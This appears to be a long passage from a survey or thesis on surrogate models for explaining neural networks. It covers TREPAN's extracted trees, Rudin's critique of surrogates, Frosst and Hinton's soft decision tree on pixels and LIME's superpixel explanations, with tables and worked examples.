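The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and the trees had at most 15 internal nodes. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik trained trees on the correct answers with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, an earlier algorithm that also uses m-of-n tests. All the figures below come from examples held out of training:

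| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the directly trained trees on all four datasets, even though they learned from an imperfect network instead of the correct answers. The difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019), in *Concept Tree*, attribute TREPAN's good performance to the extra inputs, which let it choose each test using more data.

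The fidelity scores are harder to judge, because two accurate classifiers agree on most inputs. If the tree and the network made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 72 percent of the heart patients. They agreed on 94.1 percent, so the tree apparently reproduces many of the network's mistakes. On promoters, independent mistakes would give 81 percent agreement, not far below the actual 85.7 percent.

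In practice, classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so a fairer comparison would use the agreement between the network and a C4.5 tree, which Craven and Shavlik don't report. But on heart disease, the accuracies of C4.5 and the network differ by 13.5 points, so the two can agree on at most 86.5 percent of patients. TREPAN's tree is clearly the better description of the network there. On the other three datasets, we can't tell from the published figures which tree describes the network better.

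Craven and Shavlik measured the size of the trees in two ways. They counted internal nodes, and they counted symbols, with an m-of-n test counting as $n$ symbols:

| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 nodes | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| ID2-of-3 nodes | 15.7 | 12.6 | 66.0 | 19.2 |
| TREPAN nodes | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| C4.5 symbols | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
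| ID2-of-3 symbols | 48.8 | 47.5 | 455.3 | 77.3 |
| TREPAN symbols | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

From this they argue that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as conventional ones, but neither count supports that very well. Craven's thesis shows a protein-coding tree with only two tests, but a sequence passes one of them if it meets at least 14 of 28 conditions. There are about 40 million ways to choose 14 conditions from 28. Renard and colleagues point out that people struggle to keep such combinations in mind, and that it can be even harder to understand what failing the test means.

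### What named inputs made possible

Every input in the experiment was a named feature, so Craven and Shavlik didn't need a way to produce readable inputs. The DNA features mean little to most people, but a biologist can look up what each one refers to.

Named inputs also let readers check a tree against what they already know. In the heart-disease tree in Craven's thesis, the first test classifies a patient as healthy if at least four of ten conditions hold. Most are what a doctor would expect, such as a normal resting electrocardiogram and no chest pain during exercise. But one is a fasting blood sugar above 120 mg per decilitre, which is usually a warning sign. A cardiologist would notice this and ask whether the network had learned something strange or the tree had misdescribed the network. She couldn't do this with a tree that tested the brightness of pixels.

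### Rudin's objection

The cardiologist can't get an answer from the tree alone. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogates are a poor basis for trust because one that agrees with the original model 90 percent of the time misdescribes it the other 10 percent, and the user may not know which cases those are. TREPAN's promoter trees mispredicted the network's output for one sequence in seven. Rudin adds that a surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary.

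Even where the two models agree, they may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused the tool of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that uses only the other two. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

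Rudin's alternative is to build a readable model in the first place. Like Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, she doubts that complex models are much more accurate when the data have meaningful features. TREPAN's inputs are of this kind, yet its networks beat C4.5 by between 3.0 and 13.5 points. But TREPAN's own trees came within 3.0 points of the networks on every dataset, which weakens this evidence against her. Accurate small trees existed that C4.5 had failed to find. A hospital could use the TREPAN tree instead of the network, and the tree's fidelity to the network would then no longer matter.

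But replacing the network doesn't help someone who has to investigate decisions it has already made. If a bank's network has been refusing loans for two years, an auditor has to study that network, not a new model, to find out why it refused them and whether it discriminated. Craven applied TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had built without planning to extract rules, one for predicting exchange rates and one for controlling elevators. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) used surrogates to study how existing language models estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease, with 20 known risk factors such as age, smoking and blood pressure.

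This reply justifies making surrogates but doesn't show that they are reliable. ProPublica's analysis was an audit, and an auditor looking for discrimination most needs to know which features a model uses. An auditor who can query the model can test this more directly by changing a person's race, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the output changes.

TREPAN does something similar, though it wasn't designed to. Because it draws each feature separately, race and criminal history are uncorrelated in the generated inputs, except where tests higher in the tree or the re-estimated distributions link them. If the network ignores race, a test on race then does little to predict its output. The real training examples still contain the correlation, so this only partly protects against a misleading test on race. Making the generated inputs more realistic also brings back the correlations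 that make it hard to tell which feature the network uses.

Recent work supports Rudin's distinction. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether open language models can stand in for closed ones, and found that models with matching predictions do not necessarily give the same weight to the same parts of the input. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines general-purpose networks for tables on 49 datasets, sets a stricter standard for a faithful surrogate. The surrogate must reproduce the network's probabilities, come within three points of its accuracy and agree with it well beyond chance. It must also still match the network when researchers preserve only the components the surrogate names. A surrogate that imitated a network by using race instead of the network's own features should fail that last requirement.

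### Surrogate trees for tables in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still fit trees about the size of TREPAN's. In *Interpretable Heart Disease Prediction via a Weighted Ensemble Model*, Hasnat, Jobayer and colleagues (2025) used records of 229,781 people and fitted a surrogate tree to LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The surrogate has at most four levels of tests, or 15 tests in total, and matches LightGBM's predictions on 89.9 percent of 45,957 records.

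They call this high fidelity. They seem to have scored the tree on the same records they fitted it to, but with so many records and so few tests, this probably inflates the figure only a little. A bigger problem is that most people in the data don't have heart disease. LightGBM's reported precision and recall imply that it flags about one person in five, so a surrogate that called everybody healthy would match LightGBM about 80 percent of the time.

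The tree's first test uses body mass index multiplied by a yes-or-no value for high blood pressure. Hasnat and colleagues conclude that this product is the most critical factor, but when they applied SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs, age came first and the product wasn't in the top three. The two methods measure different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but a surrogate's first test isn't a reliable guide to which inputs most affect the original model's predictions. The tree also defines younger people as those with an age of at most 0.78 on a rescaled variable, which a doctor would have to convert back before using.

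The same results illustrate Rudin's point about simple models. Hasnat and colleagues report that LightGBM had a 0.8385 probability of ranking a random person with heart disease above a random person without it. Logistic regression, which would have needed no surrogate, had a probability of 0.8355.

They didn't test whether the surrogate's structure was stable. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues measure this in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) by fitting trees to slightly different data and checking whether the trees group the same cases together. Their score, the Rand index, is the share of pairs of cases on which two trees agree, meaning that both trees put the pair in the same leaf or both split it between different leaves. Suppose one tree groups four patients as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another as {1, 2, 3} and {4}. They agree on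 three of the six pairs, so the index is 0.5.

Instability is especially likely when features are correlated. Renard and colleagues ran TREPAN on 134 US economic indicators, many of which measure nearly the same thing. Its trees matched a random forest on only 71 to 74 percent of held-out cases. The researchers warn that the choice among related indicators in a surrogate may be arbitrary and may change after a small change in the data. They therefore limited each test to one named group of indicators, such as housing or the labour market, which gave similar fidelity and, in their judgement, more readable trees. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) found a related problem with linear surrogates. Their weights varied widely on California house prices, although on some other datasets the weights were stable despite only moderate fidelity.

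One remedy is to query the original model many more times. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, prove that the test chosen at a node converges to the best one as the number of generated inputs grows. The proof assumes that a single best test exists, that the inputs cover the space uniformly and that the algorithm chooses one test at a time. Small errors can grow because an error near the top of a tree changes which inputs reach the tests below it. Lu and Lee's algorithm therefore repeats the choice at each node on fresh inputs and keeps the test chosen most often.

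Lu and Lee's guarantee covers only the randomness of the generated inputs. It applies to a fixed original model, so retraining that model could still produce a different tree. They find that uniform sampling works well with fewer than 20 continuous variables, and they warn that one global tree may be inefficient for interpreting a very large network.

*Enhancing Cost-Sensitive Tree-Based XAI Surrogate Method* (2025) reports smaller rule sets, with shorter rules on average, from trees trained with larger penalties for some errors than for others. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for querying decision trees, attaches a separate fidelity estimate to each leaf, which shows where the tree is unreliable. A doctor could then trust a rule that matches the original model 99 percent of the time and ignore one that matches it 60 percent of the time, although even a reliable rule may use the wrong features.

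When a surrogate tree has low fidelity, it's often unclear whether the tree is too small or the algorithm missed a better tree of the same size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests using methods that find a provably optimal tree for a dataset, and replacing the correct answers in that dataset with the original model's outputs. Applied to TREPAN's promoter networks, such a method could show whether a tree with 15 tests can exceed 85.7 percent.

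## A soft decision tree on raw pixels, and why pixels are poor inputs for a surrogate

TREPAN's trees were readable because people had already named the columns of the input table, but a photograph has no such columns. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree directly on pixels, with a neural network as its teacher, and expected people to follow its decisions by looking at them. Because the tree has no symbolic inputs, it is a good test of whether a surrogate for an image network needs them.

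### A tree made of filters

An ordinary decision tree compares one input with a threshold and sends the example left or right. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree uses every pixel in every test, and gives a probability for each branch instead of a definite choice. Each inner node $i$ has a filter $\mathbf{w}_i$, which is a list of weights with one weight per pixel, and a bias $b_i$. The probability that an image $\mathbf{x}$ goes right is

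$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the weighted sum plus the bias is 1.2 and $\beta$ is 1, the image goes right with probability 0.77. Frosst and Hinton added $\beta$ to make the decisions sharper. At $\beta = 3$, the same sum gives 0.97. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path.

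Each leaf learns a probability distribution over the classes during training, and afterwards it gives that same distribution for every image. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" for this reason.

To produce an output, the tree can either average all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities, or use only the leaf with the highest path probability. Averaging was slightly more accurate in Frosst and Hinton's tests, but then every filter in the tree contributes to every prediction. They therefore use the most probable leaf, so the filters on one path and the direction taken at each explain the prediction.

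### Training the tree on soft targets

C4.5 and TREPAN choose one test at a time. Frosst and Hinton fix the size of the tree first, then adjust all the filters and leaves together in many small steps, as in training a neural network. Each image's target $T$ combines its true label with the teacher network's class probabilities, which are the soft targets in Hinton and colleagues' compression method.

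According to the paper's description, training minimises the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf. Cross-entropy measures how badly one probability distribution predicts another. With $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$ for the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$ and $Q_k^\ell$ for that leaf's probability of class $k$, the loss is

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{\ell} P^\ell(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q_k^\ell$$

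The formula printed in the paper has an extra logarithm around the whole double sum. This must be a mistake, because the sum is negative and a negative number has no real logarithm.

Suppose a tree has one filter and two leaves. The left leaf assigns probability 0.9 to a 3 and 0.1 to an 8. The right leaf assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. For one blurry digit, the target is 0.3 for a 3 and 0.7 for an 8. The cross-entropy is 1.64 at the left leaf and 0.64 at the right. If the digit goes right with probability 0.7, the loss is $0.3 \times 1.64 + 0.7 \times 0.64 = 0.94$. Raising that probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.74. So training favours nearly definite decisions even when the teacher splits its probability between two classes, which suits a tree whose output comes from a single leaf.

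Early in training, a node may send almost every image the same way. The sigmoid is then almost flat, so small changes to the filter have hardly any effect and the node stays stuck. Frosst and Hinton prevent this with a penalty on unbalanced nodes. If $\alpha_i$ is the average probability of going right at node $i$, weighted by how likely each image is to reach that node, the penalty is

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big[0.5\log \alpha_i + 0.5\log(1-\alpha_i)\big]$$

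Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, not the weight on simplicity in the general formula for surrogates. A node that divides images evenly adds $0.69\lambda$, and a node that sends 99 percent of them one way adds $2.31\lambda$. An even split makes less sense deep in the tree, where a node may receive only two kinds of digit in unequal numbers. Frosst and Hinton got better results by halving the penalty at each level down.

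### Accuracy without a fidelity score

Frosst and Hinton ran their main experiment on MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They also used Connect4, where the inputs are positions in the board game and the classes are its possible outcomes, and Letter, which describes capital letters by simple numerical attributes.

| Dataset | Depth of tree | Tree trained on true labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
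|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The teacher was a convolutional network for MNIST and an ensemble of networks for Letter. Distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and its teacher on MNIST, but only about a sixth on Letter, even though Letter's inputs were not pixels.

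These figures are all accuracies, and Frosst and Hinton don't report how often a tree gives the same output as its teacher. The MNIST accuracies do limit how often that could happen, if they all come from the same test images. The distilled tree was wrong on 3.24 percent of images and the network on 0.79 percent, so both were right, and therefore agreed, on at least 95.97 percent. Their accuracies differ by 2.45 points, so they agreed on at most 97.55 percent. Likewise, the tree trained on true labels agreed with the network on at most 95.24 percent. Distillation therefore made the tree more faithful to the network, but perhaps only by making it right more often. The published figures don't show whether the tree repeats any of the network's mistakes.

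On Letter, the distilled tree's fidelity was at most 85.1 percent, so anyone using it to explain the ensemble would be wrong about the ensemble's output for at least one letter in seven.

Frosst and Hinton use the tree in place of the network once training is over, so they might answer that fidelity doesn't matter. The tree's filters explain the tree's own predictions, whatever the network would have predicted. But, as with TREPAN, replacing a network doesn't help somebody who has to explain one already in use.

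Measuring fidelity would not have been hard. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports fidelity for soft trees trained with Frosst and Hinton's technique to balance a pole on a moving cart. That task has only four inputs, such as the pole's angle, yet the best of these trees was the deepest, with nine levels of filters.

### What a reader has to inspect

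A full tree of depth 8 has 255 filters and 256 leaves. To explain how it classified one digit, a reader has to inspect the eight filters on that digit's path. Each filter has 784 weights, which makes 6,272 in total, plus the biases and the leaf's distribution. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each filter would have 150,528 weights, and eight filters would have about 1.2 million.

Ordinary trees need far fewer numbers, because each test uses one pixel. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, distilled a convolutional network into such trees. They fitted each tree to the network's ten raw scores for an image, one per digit, and took the digit with the highest predicted score as the tree's output. The network reached 99.25 percent accuracy on MNIST. A distilled tree of depth 8 reached 81.25 percent, compared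 with 80.07 percent for the better of two trees trained on the true labels. The distilled tree must therefore have disagreed with the network on at least 18 percent of the digits.

The distilled tree reached 86.55 percent at depth 10 and 88.28 percent with no limit on depth. Liu and colleagues stopped their main comparison at depth 10 because they thought deeper trees would be extremely hard for people to understand.

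At the same depth of 8, Frosst and Hinton's tree is about 15 points more accurate than Liu and colleagues' tree, but each of its tests combines 784 pixels. Liu and colleagues' tree needs at most eight comparisons per digit, which anybody could check by hand. However, knowing that the pixel in row 14, column 9 was darker than some threshold does not explain why the image shows a 4.

### Why one pixel's brightness is not a reason

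A light grey pixel can belong to a tern's wing, a cloud or a wave, and only the pixels around it show which. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) notes that someone who sees a single pixel in isolation can't tell what it means or where in the image it came from. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, observe that people rarely understand images pixel by pixel and rely instead on larger features such as strokes.

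Suppose a surrogate contains the rule "if the pixel in row 90, column 41 is brighter than 0.6, output 'tern'". A birdwatcher can check the pixel's brightness but has no grounds for accepting or rejecting the rule. The cardiologist who saw that TREPAN's tree listed high blood sugar as a sign of health could object at once, because she knew what blood sugar was. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) warns that a correlation between the colour of one pixel and the output "dog" is hard to interpret and quite likely to be a statistical accident or a flaw in the training data.

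A pixel rule can still be useful for finding flaws in the data. If all the tern photographs came from one agency that prints a white logo in the bottom left corner, a network might learn to detect the logo. A rule about a pixel in that corner would then describe the network quite well, and a reader who looked at the corner would see the problem. The rule works because the logo, unlike a bird, is always in the same place.

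### What happens when an object moves

For example, suppose the task is to decide whether a bar in a five-by-five-pixel image is vertical or horizontal. Each image contains one bright bar, three pixels long, on a dark background. A bar that runs off one side continues on the opposite side, so the edges don't matter. Each orientation therefore has 25 possible positions, and all 50 images are equally common.

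Each pixel is bright in 3 of the 25 images with a vertical bar and in 3 of the 25 with a horizontal bar, so its brightness carries no information about the bar's direction. A rule that outputs "vertical" whenever the centre pixel is bright finds 3 vertical bars, misses 22, and mislabels 3 horizontal ones.

A filter over all 25 pixels can't solve the task either. If we add up its scores for the 25 vertical bars, each weight counts three times:

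$$\sum_{\text{25 positions}} (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w} + b) = 3\sum_j w_j + 25b$$

The total for the horizontal bars is the same. Whatever the weights, if every vertical bar scores above zero, the total is above zero, so at least one horizontal bar must score above zero too.

A tree with several filters can separate vertical bars from horizontal ones. But it can't send all the vertical bars along one path and all the horizontal bars along another, because the filter where the two paths split would then separate them by itself, which no single filter can do. So for at least one orientation, two bars that differ only in position must take different paths, and the tree gives different explanations for the same content.

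With a symbolic input called "direction of the bar", one test would be enough for all 50 images. An input for the bar's colour would also keep its value when the bar moved. Tables already have inputs with fixed meanings. A patient's age is always in the age column, so the rule "age over 50" tests the same thing for every patient.

A convolutional network can solve the task because it applies one small filter at every position. A filter that responds to three bright pixels in a column will respond to a vertical bar anywhere in the image. The soft tree can't reuse its weights this way because each one belongs to a fixed pixel. To imitate a convolutional network, it has to learn the same pattern separately at each position.

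Real images are less extreme than this example. MNIST's digits are centred and of similar size, so single pixels carry some information about them. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained three models on 20,000 of these digits. A decision tree that tests single pixels classified 80 percent of the test images correctly, a convolutional network 98 percent, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees, 96 percent. Pixel tests can therefore be accurate in large numbers, but XGBoost uses too many trees for a person to read.

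Lin and Fukuyama also used SHAP to divide the credit for each prediction among the pixels. The most useful pixels differed among the three models. For the convolutional network, digits of the same class often failed to group together by their SHAP values, although the network classified them very well. Lin and Fukuyama attribute this to the same stroke, and therefore its credit, falling on different pixels in different images.

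### Checking a model one case at a time

Pixels also make a model harder to check. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a person if, given matching inputs, the person reaches conclusions that match the model's outputs. For example, a person might translate a model's inputs into "red" and "not a one", work out whether the number is even, and compare their answer with the model's output. If the two match for every possible input, the model is fully interpretable to that person.

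Checking this directly means going through every possible input. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible ten-by-ten images of black or white pixels, which is far too many to check. (Barbiero and colleagues write that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is smaller by about 50 orders of magnitude.) Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, and a successful check of one combination covers every image that has it.

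This is a good argument for concepts, but it assumes that the concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the task, which may not be true. It also overstates the problem for simple models, because a person can understand a linear model with three weights without trying every image.

### Filters that people can read

Frosst and Hinton consider their tree readable even though its inputs are pixels, writing that each decision is "at a level of abstraction that the reader can engage with directly". Their best evidence is one filter near the bottom of an MNIST tree, at a node where the only likely digits are 3 and 8. Displayed as an image, the filter picks out the two areas where extra strokes would close the open ends of a 3 and turn it into an 8.

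That is a real reason, and it is easy to understand. Counting 6,272 numbers exaggerates the difficulty, because a reader would look at eight small pictures instead. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, observe that tables become hard to visualise beyond about three dimensions, while images stay easy to understand however many dimensions they have. But they also observe that people can often understand a table's features as they are, unlike raw pixel values.

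The example is favourable, however. It comes from a tree of depth 4, with at most 15 filters, whereas the accuracy of 96.76 percent comes from a tree of depth 8. The filter separates only two digits, which differ in two places. A filter at the top of the tree has to divide ten digits into two groups, and the digits in each group may have nothing in common that is simple to describe. Frosst and Hinton also didn't ask readers to predict the tree's output from its filters, which would have tested their claim.

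The digits' fixed position matters too. If a 3 could appear anywhere in a large photograph, so could its gaps, and no single filter could mark them.

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a better counterexample in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*. They trained a single layer of weights on MNIST's raw pixels in two ways. The usual method scores a digit by a weighted sum of the pixels. Their method scores it by the distance between the image and that digit's weights, which draws the weights towards the centre of the class. Both versions were right on about 92.5 percent of images, but only the second had weights that look like digits. So how readable a model over pixels is depends partly on how it is trained, and can't be judged from its accuracy.

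Here too, the result probably depends on the digits being centred, because the average of many centred 3s still looks like a 3. Averaging many photographs of terns would produce a grey blur.

*Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) describes another way to make pixels readable. It also notes that listing the tests on a path explains little when the input is an image, so it marks all the pixels that a path tests in red on the digit itself. It reports that the red pixels nearly trace the digit's outline. The picture confirms that the tree tests the relevant part of the image, but it leaves out the thresholds and the results of the tests, so it doesn't show why the tree classifies the digit as a 3 and not an 8.

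### Rules over pixels in real photographs

Pixel models have also been trained on images other than digits. In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) trained a model made of logical rules called clauses. Each clause votes for or against a class when a small patch of pixels meets all of its conditions. Before training, the researchers converted the brightness values into yes-or-no inputs.

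With 2,500 clauses, the model classified 98.5 percent of MNIST's test images correctly. A model with 25,000 clauses was then trained to detect seven attributes, such as smiling, in colour photographs of celebrities. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.56 percent. ResNet50, a standard deep network for images, scored 88.07 percent on the same photographs.

This model can largely handle objects that change position, because it compares each clause with every patch of the image, much as a convolutional network does. Its form is also highly symbolic. Yet Shende and colleagues write that a single clause can't explain a prediction, because clauses work in combination. To explain a prediction, they add up the clauses that match the image and display the result as another image. The reader still has to judge a picture by eye, as with Frosst and Hinton's filters.

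This model and the one by Baek and colleagues both learned from true labels, so neither is a surrogate. They show how accurate and readable a model over pixels can be, but not how well it can imitate a given network.

### When the inputs have names but the tests are still hard to read

A Connect4 board is a grid of 42 squares, like a small image, but each square has its own meaning. It is empty or holds one player's piece, and a player can say why it matters. Frosst and Hinton report that the first filter of their Connect4 tree separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. They conclude that the two kinds of game develop differently, which a player could learn from.

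But a named square can still be a poor input for a short tree. A player wins with four pieces in a row anywhere on the board, so moving the row by one column changes which squares it covers but not the result. "Four in a row" would therefore be a much better input than any single square. Liu and colleagues' tree with one square per test reached 70.7 percent accuracy at depth 8. The first player wins in 65.83 percent of their examples, so a model that always predicted a first-player win would have done almost as well.

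Weighted sums can also make a tree hard to interpret when its inputs are not pixels. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) notes that trees whose tests combine many features are hard to interpret on most datasets. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that trees that test one feature at a time are much easier to read than soft trees on simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a soft tree for planning bridge maintenance reached about 90 percent accuracy, while an ordinary tree stayed below 58 percent. The paper still concludes that the soft tree, with 445 parameters, offers little or no interpretability.

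On photographs, Frosst and Hinton's tree has very long sums and inputs that are hard to interpret. Replacing its pixels with concepts would not by itself shorten the sums.

### Recent trees for tables and images

Recent work that builds on the soft tree has mostly used tabular data. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) presents a new implementation and demonstrates it on heart failure records. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (Suh and Jha, 2026) cites Frosst and Hinton as a precedent for training a restricted student on a network's soft targets. Its students are networks of logical operations such as "and" and "or", tested on 20 tabular datasets.

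Suh and Jha also judge their students by accuracy. They report improvements of up to 15 percent, and some students were more accurate than their teachers, so those students must sometimes have disagreed with their teachers.

Recent decision trees for images tend to avoid raw pixels. *ACT* (2025) states that classical trees can't work directly on images or text, and replaces tests on features with questions in ordinary language. Liu and colleagues' trees show that "can't" is too strong, but they were neither accurate nor informative. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) uses a tree of 65 nodes to identify traffic signs. The tree tests the sign's shape first and, if it is a triangle, then tests whether it contains an exclamation mark. A language model drafted the tree, a person corrected it, and a model that accepts both images and text answers each question.

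*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes trees that sort photographs into 200 species of bird by testing concepts, and pass some photographs on to an opaque model. When a tree classifies a photograph itself, the path through the tree fully explains the prediction, and every other photograph whose concepts follow that path gets the same prediction. This is the advantage that Barbiero and colleagues describe. However, in both the traffic-sign tree and the bird tree, a neural network still supplies the inputs that the tree tests.

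Schwalbe's requirement of symbolic inputs is therefore slightly too strict if the aim is only to let a person follow one decision. The filter that separates 3 from 8 has no named inputs, but people can still recognise its shape and describe what it does in their own words. However, they have no way to check the description. Two readers may describe the same picture of weights differently, and there are no labels to settle who is right. If an input is named "closed loop", somebody can mark the closed loops in a thousand images and count how often the input is correct.

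## LIME: a local linear model over image segments

A single pixel means little to a reader, but a patch of several hundred may show a bird's tail or part of a wave. LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") uses such patches as the inputs of a linear surrogate that imitates a network near one image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a method for any classifier. Like TREPAN, it needs only the network's outputs.

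### How LIME fits the surrogate

For an image $x$ and one class, such as "tern", LIME works in five steps:

1. Cut the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many edited copies of the image, and grey out a random subset of superpixels in each.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability of "tern".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
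5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from which superpixels are visible.

If $z$ is an edited copy, $z'$ is a list with a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every hidden one. The network $f$ receives $z$, and the surrogate $g$ receives only $z'$. The surrogate that LIME returns is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

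These are the two terms of the general formula for surrogates, one for imitation and one for simplicity. LIME adds $\pi_x$, which gives more weight to errors on copies close to the original image. $D$ is the distance between a copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty $\Omega(g)$ to zero if the linear model has at most $K$ non-zero weights, and to infinity otherwise. Finding the best $K$ superpixels exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. According to *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026), the standard software now differs from the LIME paper: it fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour by default, and uses ridge regression, which shrinks weights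 without setting them to zero.

### An example with three segments

Suppose a photograph of a tern has only three superpixels, which happen to cover the tail, the head and the water. There are eight ways to hide them, so LIME can try them all. Let $D^2$ be the number of hidden superpixels, and choose $\sigma$ so that each hidden one halves the copy's weight. The network's outputs are invented:

| Tail | Head | Water | Weight of copy | Network | Surrogate |
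|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The best linear fit, with a constant term, is

$$g(z') = 0.23 + 0.4\,\text{tail} + 0.1\,\text{head} + 0.2\,\text{water}$$

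Showing the tail raises the network's output by 0.3 when the head is visible and by 0.6 when it is hidden. A linear model has only one weight for the tail, so that weight is an average of the two effects. Copies with a visible head count twice as much in the fit, so the tail's weight is $(2 \times 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4$.

The head gets a weight of 0.1 even though hiding it in the original photograph changes nothing. The head matters only when the tail is also hidden. If $K$ is 2, LIME drops the head and reports the tail and the water, and a birdwatcher would learn that the network relies partly on the background.

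Real images have too many combinations of segments to try them all. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) used LIME's defaults of 50 superpixels and 1,000 edited copies, out of about $10^{15}$ possible copies. Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, Google's image network. Lindl and colleagues needed about 4.4 seconds for a later version of Inception on a modern graphics processor.

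### Halfway between a pixel and a concept

*LIMEtree* (2020) credits LIME with extending surrogates from features people can already understand, such as height and weight, to images and text. Superpixels meet part of Schwalbe's requirement for symbolic inputs, because a person can often recognise what one shows and its value is either yes or no. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, for which Inception's top answer was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. The superpixels with positive weights for that answer included the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

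But nothing in the surrogate identifies the patch as a fretboard. The reader has to name it, and has to do the same for the next photograph, where the twelfth superpixel may be a patch of carpet. Ribeiro and colleagues met this problem when they tried to summarise a whole classifier with a few representative explanations. For text, they could add up a word's importance over many documents, because "Posting" is the same word in each. For images, they needed a way to compare superpixels across photographs, such as by colour, which they left for future work.

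LIME's inputs also describe something different from TREPAN's. A patient's age is a fact about the patient, whereas a 0 in $z'$ means that LIME has hidden part of the picture. Every unedited photograph has the value 1 for all its superpixels, so the surrogate for one photograph of a tern can't classify another. A local linear model over concepts such as "forked tail" could at least use the same inputs for every photograph.

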